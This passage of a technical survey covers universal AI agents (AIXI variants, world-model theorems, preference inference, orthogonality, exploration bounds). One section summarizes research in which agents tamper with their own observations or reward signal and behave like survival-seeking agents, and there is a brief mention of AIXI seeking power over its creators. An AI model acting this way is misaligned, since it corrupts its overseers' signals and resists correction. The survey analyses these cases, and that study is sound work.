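where $w$ is the starting weight of the true program, and $r$ is the highest odds that a blank falls to the agent. If the true program has a weight of $2^{-100}$ and the coin is fair, the bound is about 69. If the agent has to fill nine blanks out of ten, it is about 624. When each question has one correct answer, the same number limits the expected number of mistakes over an infinite future.

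The proof first bounds the error on the answers that the world reveals, as in Solomonoff induction. Because the coin is independent of the answer, the expected error on the agent's blanks is the expected error on the revealed answers multiplied by the odds. The theorem assumes that a program in the mixture generates the world's side of the transcript. It does not apply if someone selects which answers to reveal after seeing them, or if the agent can recognize its own blanks in advance.

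With a suitable worksheet, the agent can learn any computable rule for answering questions. A question could describe a small decision problem, with rewards and a horizon, and the answer could be the optimal strategy. An agent that learns this rule solves new problems of the same kind and behaves like a reward maximizer. Other questions on the same worksheet could require the agent to obey a safety constraint or apologize politely. Ortega therefore regards reward maximization as one pattern of behaviour among many. The agent can learn this pattern only if its world contains demonstrations of it, though, and it will reproduce the demonstrated strategies even if they are poor. Ortega does not claim that the agent earns optimal reward or is safe, and he reports no experiments.

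### Embedded agents

Meulemans and colleagues also use a single mixture for actions and percepts, but their agents pursue reward. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a rule that generates both the agent's actions and the responses to them. Unlike Ortega, they let the agent's own actions change the hypotheses' weights. In Self-AIXI, an action can change only the beliefs about the agent's policy. For Meulemans and colleagues' agents, it can also change the forecast of the environment, for instance when the environment contains another agent built from the same base model.

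A universal prior gives more weight to universes with such similarities. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, the description of a universe with two copies of it has to include those bits only once. That universe therefore has about $2^{1000}$ times the weight of any particular universe that is otherwise the same but has two unrelated policies of that length.

The Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence framework covers several ways of choosing actions. One agent plans over the whole future and ignores its self-model. Another searches $k$ steps ahead and uses its self-model to estimate the reward beyond that point. With $k = 1$, its decision rule is like Self-AIXI's, except that the agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings are linked. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, the $k$-step agent converges to the agent that plans over the whole future,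 for any $k$.

The convergence theorem for predictions requires a grain of truth, and the true universe includes the agent. Changing the agent's prior can change its behaviour, and so change the universe it has to predict. The planning agents also need their mixture to give every possible history a positive probability, because otherwise an agent would have no forecast of what would follow an action it was certain not to take. Besides using reflective oracles, Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult.

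### What remains of the planner

These designs differ in what they model and in how many maximizations over actions their decision rules contain.

| Agent | Models the environment | Models its own actions | Maximizations per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Yes | No | One at every future step |
| Self-AIXI | Yes | Yes | One |
| AIQI | No | Only through their effect on returns | One |
| Ortega's imitation agent | Yes | Yes | None |
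| Embedded agents | Yes | Yes | From one to one at every future step |

Catt and colleagues classify Self-AIXI as an agent that learns but doesn't plan, and they describe the effort of planning as having moved into prediction. This reading reflects a real computational difference. Self-AIXI's values are averages, and one can estimate an average by sampling. If returns lie between 0 and 1, 10,000 sampled futures will usually estimate the average return to within 0.01, however many futures are possible. Finding the best of $10^{10}$ action sequences has no comparable shortcut in general. AIQI needs even less, just one forecast for each available action.

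On the other reading, picking the action with the highest predicted return is still a minimal form of planning. If AIQI picked all its actions at random, its forecasts would become accurate for random behaviour, but its behaviour would never improve. If Self-AIXI sampled its actions from $\zeta$, it would only keep acting as it already does. In both agents, this single maximization is the only step that favours higher reward, and the optimality proofs work by adding up the small losses that remain after it.

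Kim and Lee describe AIQI as evaluating its current policy and improving it at every step. Policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm for known Markov decision processes, alternates between the same two operations. A planner can run many rounds of policy iteration before acting, while AIQI spreads the rounds over its lifetime. AIQI can fail when it learns from a record of someone else's behaviour because the record allows it only one round of improvement on that behaviour.

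If a planner must by definition use a world model, AIQI has no planner and Self-AIXI has a very small one. The second reading describes both agents better, because their pursuit of reward depends on the maximization. The first reading is partly right, because most of the computation has moved into prediction.

Ortega's agent is the strongest case for the first reading because it does no maximization. But it pursues reward only if its transcripts contain examples of reward-seeking, and then the optimization happens in the programs it has learned or in whatever produced the examples.

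Someone who built only AIQI's return predictor would have done nearly all the work of building an agent, even if they didn't intend to build one. They would only need to add a step that compares the predicted return for each action and takes the action with the highest.

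## Proofs that pursuing many goals requires a world model

AIQI is designed without an environment model, but it pursues only one reward. An agent that can take on many goals has to find out which actions lead to each new one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that does this well enough must have learned how its environment responds to its actions, whatever its architecture or training. The proof is an algorithm that takes only the agent's policy and returns a world model.

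### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem covers Markov decision processes with finitely many states and no fixed reward. The agent can see the state, the transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, so there are no traps.

A simple goal is a set of states or actions that the agent should reach now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence is a list of simple goals to complete in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of goals in it. A composite goal is a choice between sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any of them. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine by following set steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a composite goal is the depth of its longest sequence.

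The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it takes the goal as an input along with its history. It has a failure rate of $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth $n$ or less, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80 percent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72 percent of the time. The definition concerns only results, so it doesn't require the agent to have consistent preferences or to reason in any particular way.

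### How an agent's choices reveal probabilities

Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.3, and we want to learn this number from a robot's behaviour. We give the robot an either-or goal. It must raise one arm and then push the closed door ten times. It succeeds if it raises its left arm and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it raises its right arm and the door opens more than $k$ times.

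The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its only decision is which arm to raise. The chance of at most two openings is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. The best policy therefore raises the right arm for every $k$ up to 2 and the left arm from 3 onwards. We try each $k$ in turn and watch only the first action. The action switches at 3, so we estimate the probability as 3/10.

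An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. With a failure rate of 0.4 it could already raise its left arm at $k=2$, because 0.38 is more than 60 percent of 0.62. With a failure rate of 0.1 it couldn't. In general, Richens and colleagues show that the switch lies within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the average number of openings. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal (pushing the door and getting the required result) and the opening gesture adds one, so $N$ attempts require a depth of $n = 2N+1$. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, then

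$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11, which allows five attempts, and 0.075 at depth 101, which allows 50. Even a poor agent's behavior can give an accurate estimate if its goals are deep enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound falls to 0.075 at depth 901.

Rare events are the exception. If $p$ is 0.01 and the failure rate is 0.1, the bound at depth 101 is 0.015. This exceeds $p$, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

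Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the table of transition probabilities. The proof requires competence only at these diagnostic goals, about $n$ for each transition. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, because an agent trained without an explicit model must still learn an implicit one.

### A test with 20 states

The researchers tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 after 500 steps of training and 0.034 after 10,000.

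Deeper goals barely improved on this, with errors of 0.155 and 0.031 at depth 600. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own limited data. Taking 10,000 random steps gives about 100 tries of each action in each state, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03.

In every setting, the agents failed completely at some goals. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, which makes the theorem's bound useless, yet the algorithm still worked well on average. But these agents were all model-based, designed to learn a model from their data and plan with it. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can recover such a model from their actions alone, but not that agents trained without a model acquire one.

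### Agents that care only about the next step

The second theorem concerns an agent that is optimal for every goal about the next state but has no guaranteed competence at goals that take more steps. If pushing opens a door with probability 0.6 and pulling with probability 0.3, this agent only has to know that pushing is better. It would behave the same way if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. No procedure can narrow down a transition probability from such an agent's policy, so the agent need not encode a world model.

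How much an agent's choices reveal also depends on the kind of bets it is offered, not just on how far ahead it looks. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies agents that bet on whether an event will follow a given sequence of actions. Yes-or-no bets don't reveal the event's probability, because "yes" is the right answer at both 0.6 and 0.9. But suppose the agent can bet either on the event or on a lottery with a known chance of winning. As we raise the lottery's chance, the agent switches to it once it becomes the better bet, so the switching point indicates the event's probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no mistakes, the typical (root-mean-square) error in this estimate is at most 0.05, even for an event one step away.

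In the door example, the repeated pushes serve the same purpose as the lotteries, providing a scale against which the agent must compare the probability. Goals that reward fine comparisons force an agent to know a probability precisely, and long sequences are one way to produce such comparisons.

### Random choices, hidden states and uneven skill

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. An agent that flips a coin to decide which arm to raise succeeds half the time whatever $k$ is, so its failure rate on these goals is never above 1/2, and its choices reveal nothing about the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that a failure rate below 1/2 is enough to recover a model from a randomized policy, though with a weaker guarantee. For a transition probability of 0.5, a failure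 rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the bound on the error in the recovered probability rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. With 50 attempts, the original either-or goal is a choice among $2^{50}$ sequences, one for each possible pattern of successes and failures. A choice between two sequences, such as three openings in a row or eight failures in a row, is enough for a deterministic agent.

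The same paper extends the theorem to agents that can't see the true state. It holds even for an agent that sees nothing. This is possible because the goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will sooner or later make all its attempts at the door. But it still needs to know the probability to choose its first action. Because the goals refer to true states, the agent might achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions.

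Nayebi does state goals in terms of observations, and derives what the agent must remember. For example, suppose an agent is in one of two corridors that look identical, and must bet on whether the door at the end will open. The door opens with probability 0.75 in one corridor and 0.25 in the other, and only the route there reveals which corridor the agent is in. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the two routes, it has to bet the same way in both corridors and wins half its bets on average, while an agent that remembered the route would win three quarters. A low failure rate on such bets therefore requires a memory that distinguishes the routes. The result assumes only that the average failure rate is low, which is much more realistic than assuming competence at every goal.

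In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from how unrealistic the stronger assumption can be. They prove that if an agent is suboptimal and chooses its actions from the present state alone, without randomness, no single failure rate below 1 holds for it at every depth. Small losses can multiply. An agent whose chance of completing each of 500 independent sub-goals is 99 percent of the best possible has less than 1 percent of the best possible chance of completing them all.

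Lu and colleagues therefore certify a model one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between getting a result exactly $r$ times in $n$ attempts and getting it exactly $r+1$ times. The better choice changes when the result's true probability passes $(r+1)/(n+1)$. For a probability of 0.5 and 100 attempts, their error bound is about 0.008 if the failure rate on these goals is 0.01, and 0.037 if it is 0.1.

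In a maze with 625 states, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay at certified transitions. In a second task, they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, and the agent often got stuck in loops. Certification requires the true probability from another source, such as a simulator. It can therefore be used to audit an agent in a known environment, but we can't learn about an unknown environment from it alone.

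An agent with a narrow set of skills needs less knowledge. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that an agent that can carry out a set of instructed skills, such as picking up an uncovered block, must contain a partial world model. In their simulated robot tasks, a planner that considered only feasible actions earned more reward than one that used a full world model, because it had fewer branches to search.

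### How much causal knowledge goals require

In a related 2024 theorem, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Richens and colleagues combine the two results to show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

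Suppose a room contains a lamp and a light sensor, and both can change within a single time step. An agent that only has to bring about certain combinations of lamp and sensor states needs to know how likely each combination is after each of its actions. Those probabilities may be the same whether the lamp triggers the sensor or the sensor switches the lamp. If someone covers the sensor, the agent needs to know which is the case to predict how this will affect the lamp.

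The table also leaves out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves that even a perfect record of what each action leads to doesn't, in general, determine this. For example, if pushing and pulling each open a door half the time, those probabilities don't determine whether a door that stayed shut when pushed would have opened if pulled.

### A recoverable model is not yet a plan

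Richens and colleagues make clear that their theorem shows the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan.

A robot could, for instance, store a list of answers: right arm for $k$ up to 2, left arm from 3. Anyone who reads the list can infer that the door opens about 30 percent of the time, though the robot never calculates anything from that number. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With ten values of $k$ for each, 20,000 stored answers and a set of directions for reaching each state would satisfy the theorem's requirements on the diagnostic goals. Whoever or whatever filled in the list needed the information, but the search for good actions could have happened long before the robot acted. Finding out whether some trained networks plan therefore requires looking inside them.

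Conversely, an agent may have an accurate model but a poor planner, and so fail at too many goals for the algorithm to recover that model. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly, one can construct a false world model under which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer may therefore be unable to tell from behaviour alone whether the agent has a poor planner or a false model.

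### Whether behaviour reveals goals and planners

In the door example we chose the robot's goals and assumed that it was competent at pursuing them. When we watch a person, we usually know neither their goals nor how well they pursue them. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer rewards from behaviour, and they typically assume that people choose the best action, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so we would like to infer their way of planning along with their reward.

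Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine an agent's planner or its reward function. They define a planner as any function that turns a reward function into a policy, including one whose policies earn little reward. Even if an observer knows the environment and the complete policy, many pairs of planner and reward function fit that policy equally well.

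Take someone who always pulls lever L and never lever R. Three quite different accounts produce this behaviour:

| Planner | Reward for L | Reward for R | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | L |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | L |
| Fixed rule: picks L whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | L |

On the first account the person likes L, on the second they dislike it and reliably act against their own interests, and on the third they have no preference. One can construct all three accounts for any policy. The first assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, the second reverses both the reward and the planner, and the third treats the whole policy as a fixed rule. Because this works for any number of situations, watching the person for longer doesn't help to tell the accounts apart.

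Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the strange ones here, as the universal prior does in Solomonoff's predictor. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The fixed rule with no reward is hardly more complex than the policy, so it is among the simplest pairs. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's real reward from its opposite either.

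The reasonable account is probably more complex, since it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for chocolate and wine. A reasonable account would include this influence as a bias and specify its size for each person and product. If this took 1,000 bits beyond those needed for the policy, a universal prior would give the reasonable account only about $2^{-1000}$ times the weight of the fixed rule. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable account. The result also depends on a suitable programming language, since one could design a language that gives the right answer a very short code.

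People do infer each other's preferences, and they often agree about what those preferences are. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation is that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that an AI system would need some of them too, because it couldn't learn them from observation alone.

The two theorems are compatible because Richens and colleagues assume what Armstrong and Mindermann leave open. An anti-rational robot would raise the wrong arm every time and exceed any reasonable failure rate. By requiring competence at goals we have chosen, the first theorem rules out both this robot and a robot that ignores its goals. What one can infer depends on what one already knows:

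| Known | Assumption about the planner | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | It is optimal | The policy, by ordinary planning |
| World model and policy | It is optimal or nearly so | The goal, though fully only with policies from several environments |
| Policy for many known goals | It is competent | An approximate world model |
| World model and policy | None | Neither the goal nor the planner |

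Competence at many goals therefore implies predictive knowledge, but none of these proofs supports the converse. The transition table recovered from an agent is enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal in that environment. A planner could use the same table to get the door open or to get it shut, and the table doesn't determine which goal the planner pursues.

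## Theory of replacing the goal while keeping the world model

Replacing the bracketed sum of rewards in AIXI's formula with any other function $u(a_1e_1\dots a_me_m)$ of the agent's history leaves the forecasts unchanged. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the resulting agent utility-based AIXI. Its percepts need not include a reward. Safety is part of Wyeth and Hutter's motive, since ordinary AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

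In the first lever example, where R has a 0.3 probability of being the better lever, a reward-maximizing agent's best first pull depends on how many steps it has left. A reward-minimizing agent with the same two hypotheses and the same weights starts with R at every horizon. With three steps left, starting with R gives it an expected total reward of 0.6, because it switches to L if R gives a reward. Starting with L would give it 0.95.

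Ordinary AIXI starts out uncertain about what earns reward, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and has to learn this along with everything else. An agent with a built-in utility function is given the value of every complete history from the start, and is uncertain only about which histories its actions will lead to.

### What the formula supports

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for the much broader orthogonality thesis, his name for the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows for a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that may not have the memory for a complex goal, or an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent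 for long.

Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal isn't impossibly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He uses AIXI to argue this in theory, because one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal. He considers the thesis trivially true for designs with a separate utility function that a programmer can replace. Neural networks, evolved programs and humans don't have this structure, so he argues separately that the thesis holds for them.

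In one argument, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like agent with some goal $G$ and unlimited resources, which designs an agent that could exist in our world and would pursue $G$. If no efficient real-world agent could have this goal, the designer would fail, and so would a highly motivated human society with a million years to try. Armstrong finds that very hard to believe, though he doesn't claim to have proved that people could build such agents.

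For every suitable utility function, AIXI's formula defines an agent that makes the same forecasts from the same history and maximizes expected utility under its prior. The formula does not support Armstrong's stronger claim that AIXI is more successful than any other agent, up to a constant. Leike and Hutter later showed that an unfavourable prior can ruin AIXI's performance, and changing the utility function does not guarantee that this will be avoided.

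The formula also doesn't show how hard it is to install a goal in a trained system, or which goals such systems tend to have. Bostrom notes that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that discussions move from the claim of possibility to a much stronger one, partly because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts the logical possibility but argues that goals that favour intelligence and keeping options open have an advantage among agents that compete and improve themselves. AIXI's formula can't settle that question, because it doesn't describe how agents come into existence.

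### Infinite futures and missing predictions

If the agent's lifetime is finite, there is always a best policy, because there are only finitely many policies. For infinite lifetimes, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that histories that agree for long enough must have almost the same utility. A discounted sum of rewards meets this condition. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps carry less than one percent of the total weight.

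They give an example of what can go wrong without continuity. An agent receives a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at step $t$. Acting at step 10 brings 0.9 and acting at step 11 brings about 0.91. No policy is best, because waiting one more step is always better but waiting forever brings nothing. Continuity fails because endless waiting is worth 0, while histories that match it for any given number of steps can be worth nearly 1.

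A continuous goal always has a best policy, but some discontinuous goals have one too. For example, the goal of pressing a button at least once is discontinuous for the same reason, but an agent can achieve it by pressing the button immediately.

The universal prior causes a different difficulty because some of its programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the next percept can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter consider two interpretations of the missing probability. It could be the chance that the agent dies, in which case the designer must also assign utilities to histories that end. Or it could represent ignorance about what comes next. Under this second interpretation, they evaluate a policy by assuming that the missing probability is distributed over possible futures in the worst way for that policy.

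The choice between these interpretations can change the agent's behaviour. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the predictions stop before the payment. The reward at step 1 has a weight of 1/2, and the weight halves at each later step. If a stop means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, less than the 1 from always choosing action 1. If a stop means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays at least 1 per step, because no smaller reward exists in this environment. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better policy.

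The death interpretation also makes the agent sensitive to subtracting a constant from every reward, which normally wouldn't matter. If both rewards drop by 3, action 1 pays −2 and action 2 pays −1. Always choosing action 1 is then worth −2, while always choosing action 2 is worth only −1/3 because the agent soon dies and stops losing reward. Wyeth and Hutter cite a 2016 study by Martin, Everitt and Hutter that found such suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards.

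For the usual AIXI, whose rewards are never negative and can be zero, both interpretations of the missing probability give the same values. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this probability matches a real chance of death. Treating it as ignorance can make the agent's values easier to compute, but they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

### An agent that can alter its own inputs

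Even a goal that meets all these conditions may not produce the behaviour its designer wanted. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compares four agents with the same kind of predictor and planner but different utility functions and horizons. Each agent has a "delusion box" between the world and its sensors, which it can program to replace its observations with any others.

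| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses as possible | Avoids using it constantly |

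The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists to use it. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, a probability above 2/3 that the box exists is enough. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because observations it has programmed itself can't teach it much about the outside world. Ring and Orseau present these results as informal arguments rather than theorems.

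The first three agents correctly predict that the box will give them the percepts they value, and their utility functions don't distinguish these percepts from genuine ones. Utility-based AIXI partly remedies this because its utility function covers actions as well as percepts. A designer could assign low utility to every history in which the agent reprograms the box, but would have to know in advance which actions do that.

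Ring and Orseau then also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward as long as its code remains intact. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also come to resemble survival agents, although they may have to choose between using the box and watching for danger. Replacing one of these goals with another would therefore change the agent's behaviour less than the difference between the goals suggests.

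### Goals defined over a model's objects

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, shows that a goal defined in terms of things in the world, such as the temperature of a room, can lose its meaning when the agent's model improves. A designer might choose such a goal, instead of one defined by percepts, to try to avoid the delusion box. De Blanc's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The agent now predicts better but can't work out what its goal requires. De Blanc calls the set of states or objects in a model its ontology, and calls this problem an ontological crisis.

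AIXI avoids ontological crises because its possible percepts stay the same however much its model changes. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want an agent to make in the world.

De Blanc proposes translating the old goal into the new model. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end, but then learns that there are five places. De Blanc looks for a mapping that assigns each new place a probability distribution over the old ones, and a second mapping in the other direction. With a good pair of mappings, one can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating into the old model, predicting there and translating back. The same should work in reverse, and both models should predict the same observations.

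A simple search for the best pair matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It matched the new middle place to the two old inner places, with a probability of about one half each. Under this translation, the right end has utility 1 and every other place has utility 0, as one would hope.

This was an easy case, because the agent can see when it is at an end. If its goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same mapping would give the new second place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, and nothing in the old goal determines whether that is correct. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The task would be harder still for AIXI, because its mixture contains infinitely many programs that may have no objects in common, and the goal would have to be translated into each one.

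### Collecting data for any reward

When an agent uses a learned model instead of the ideal predictor, it can also fail at a new goal because the old goal determined which data it collected. An agent that never pulled lever R has no evidence about what R does, even if its new goal depends on R. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) cites work showing that models trained to predict accurately often transfer poorly to new tasks, even when the environment still responds to actions in the same way.

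*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) studies how much data an agent needs to be ready for any goal. The agent first explores without rewards for a number of episodes, and the environment resets after each episode of $H$ steps. The agent then receives a reward function, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and must use only the data it has already collected to find a policy whose expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The same data must be enough for every possible reward function, including one that an adversary has designed.

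For each state and time step, their algorithm defines a reward for being in that state at that time and uses an ordinary learning method to find policies that get there. It then collects data by running policies chosen at random from all those it found. From this data it estimates the transition probabilities that a standard planner uses. It can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they barely affect any policy's expected reward.

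With $S$ states and $A$ actions, Jin and colleagues' algorithm requires a number of episodes proportional to $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. They proved that no algorithm can manage with fewer than about $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. Later algorithms reduced the requirement to

$$\frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that this is the best possible when the transition probabilities can differ from step to step. For a single reward function known in advance, the corresponding number is $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$. Being ready for any reward therefore multiplies the amount of data by the number of states, which means about 1,000 times as many episodes in an environment with 1,000 states.

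An action that can lead to any of 1,000 final states shows where the extra factor comes from. If the agent already knows the reward for each state, it only needs to estimate the action's average reward, and a few hundred tries are enough to get within about 0.05. If it learns the rewards only after trying the action, it needs to estimate the whole distribution over the 1,000 states, because many small errors can cancel out under one reward function and add up under another. This takes roughly 1,000 times as many tries.

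A designer who can list the candidate goals beforehand avoids most of this extra data collection. Ridel and Cohen give an algorithm that doesn't need the extra factor of $S$ at high accuracy, provided the list isn't exponentially long. But all these results assume episodes that restart. An agent that can't restart can't safely collect data about everything, since some of its tests may do permanent damage.

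### Models trained for a single goal

A designer can also build the old goal into the model's training. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this for agents that can't model everything. Their starting point is the Bellman update, the calculation a planner uses to evaluate a policy $\pi$:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\bigr].$$

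Here $v$ assigns a value to every state, $\pi$ gives the action $a$, and the model gives the next state $s'$. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same updates for every policy and value function in those sets. A planner that needs only those updates gets the same results from either model.

A world with two rooms, red and blue, shows how little this may require. From either room, going left leads to the red room with probability 0.9, and going right leads there with probability 0.1. Suppose a learned model swaps these two probabilities. Under the old goal, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in both rooms, so with a discount factor of 0.9 each room is worth 10. The update for either action is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ whatever the chance of reaching the red room, so the model gives the correct values for this goal despite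 its error.

Now suppose a new goal gives a reward of 1 only for entering the red room. Going left would average 0.9 per step. A planner that uses the learned model goes right and averages 0.1, which is less than the 0.5 it would get by choosing at random.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model remains. If the model must give the right update for every action, one value function that distinguishes the rooms is enough to identify the true model in the two-room world, and 1,000 linearly independent value functions are always enough in a world with 1,000 states. Richens and colleagues similarly prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have an accurate model.

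Ignoring irrelevant details can be an advantage when a model serves a single goal. Grimm and colleagues used three small tasks to compare limited-capacity models trained for value equivalence with ones trained to predict the next state. Planning with the value-equivalent models gave better results, especially when capacity was tightly limited. They argue that the game-playing system MuZero learns its model in roughly the same way. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model is often inaccurate for evaluating policies that differ from those that collected its data, even though the reward stays the same.

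### Writing in a goal and pursuing it well

*Orthogonality Thesis*, an AI Alignment Forum page edited by Yudkowsky and others, distinguishes the claim that agents with any goal can exist from the stronger claim that making an intelligent agent pursue a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. In its example, an alien offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make, and people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many.

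The example is convincing because people already know about metal, machines and factories. They learned this for other purposes, but in enough detail to help them make paperclips. The two-room model has no such extra knowledge. A planner using it can switch to the new goal immediately and search perfectly for the best actions, yet still do worse than chance.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values on similar grounds. It argues that decision theory simply assumes this separation, but that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Bitter tastes, for instance, signal possible poison. Value equivalence makes this objection precise, because what a model leaves out can depend on the goal it was built for.

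This is a strong objection to the idea that one can always change a trained agent's goal without loss. It is less effective against the stronger claim on Yudkowsky's page, which is about whether a capable agent with a given goal can exist, not whether one can make it by converting an agent with another goal. In the two-room world, an agent that had the new goal from the start would have learned to go left after only a few tries of each action.

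## Experiments that pair a learned model with a planner

MC-AIXI-CTW, the benchmark in the Self-AIXI and AIQI experiments, implements AIXI's predictor and planner as separate pieces of code, so an experimenter can replace one without changing the other. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced the agent and tested it on nine problems, from a four-cell maze to a version of Pacman where the player has no map and can see only along straight corridors.

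The predictor uses context tree weighting, which gives simpler rules more weight. In most of the problems, it bases each prediction on up to 96 previous bits. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search.

In each test, the agent first explored and learned. Veness and colleagues then switched exploration off and recorded the average reward per step. They also tested a one-step planner in place of the tree search, which tries each possible first action, continues with random actions, and picks the first action with the best average result. The table shows how much experience and search the full agent needed for near-optimal play, and the reward each planner earned with those resources.

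| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulated futures per decision | Reward, tree search | Reward, one-step planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese Maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
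| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
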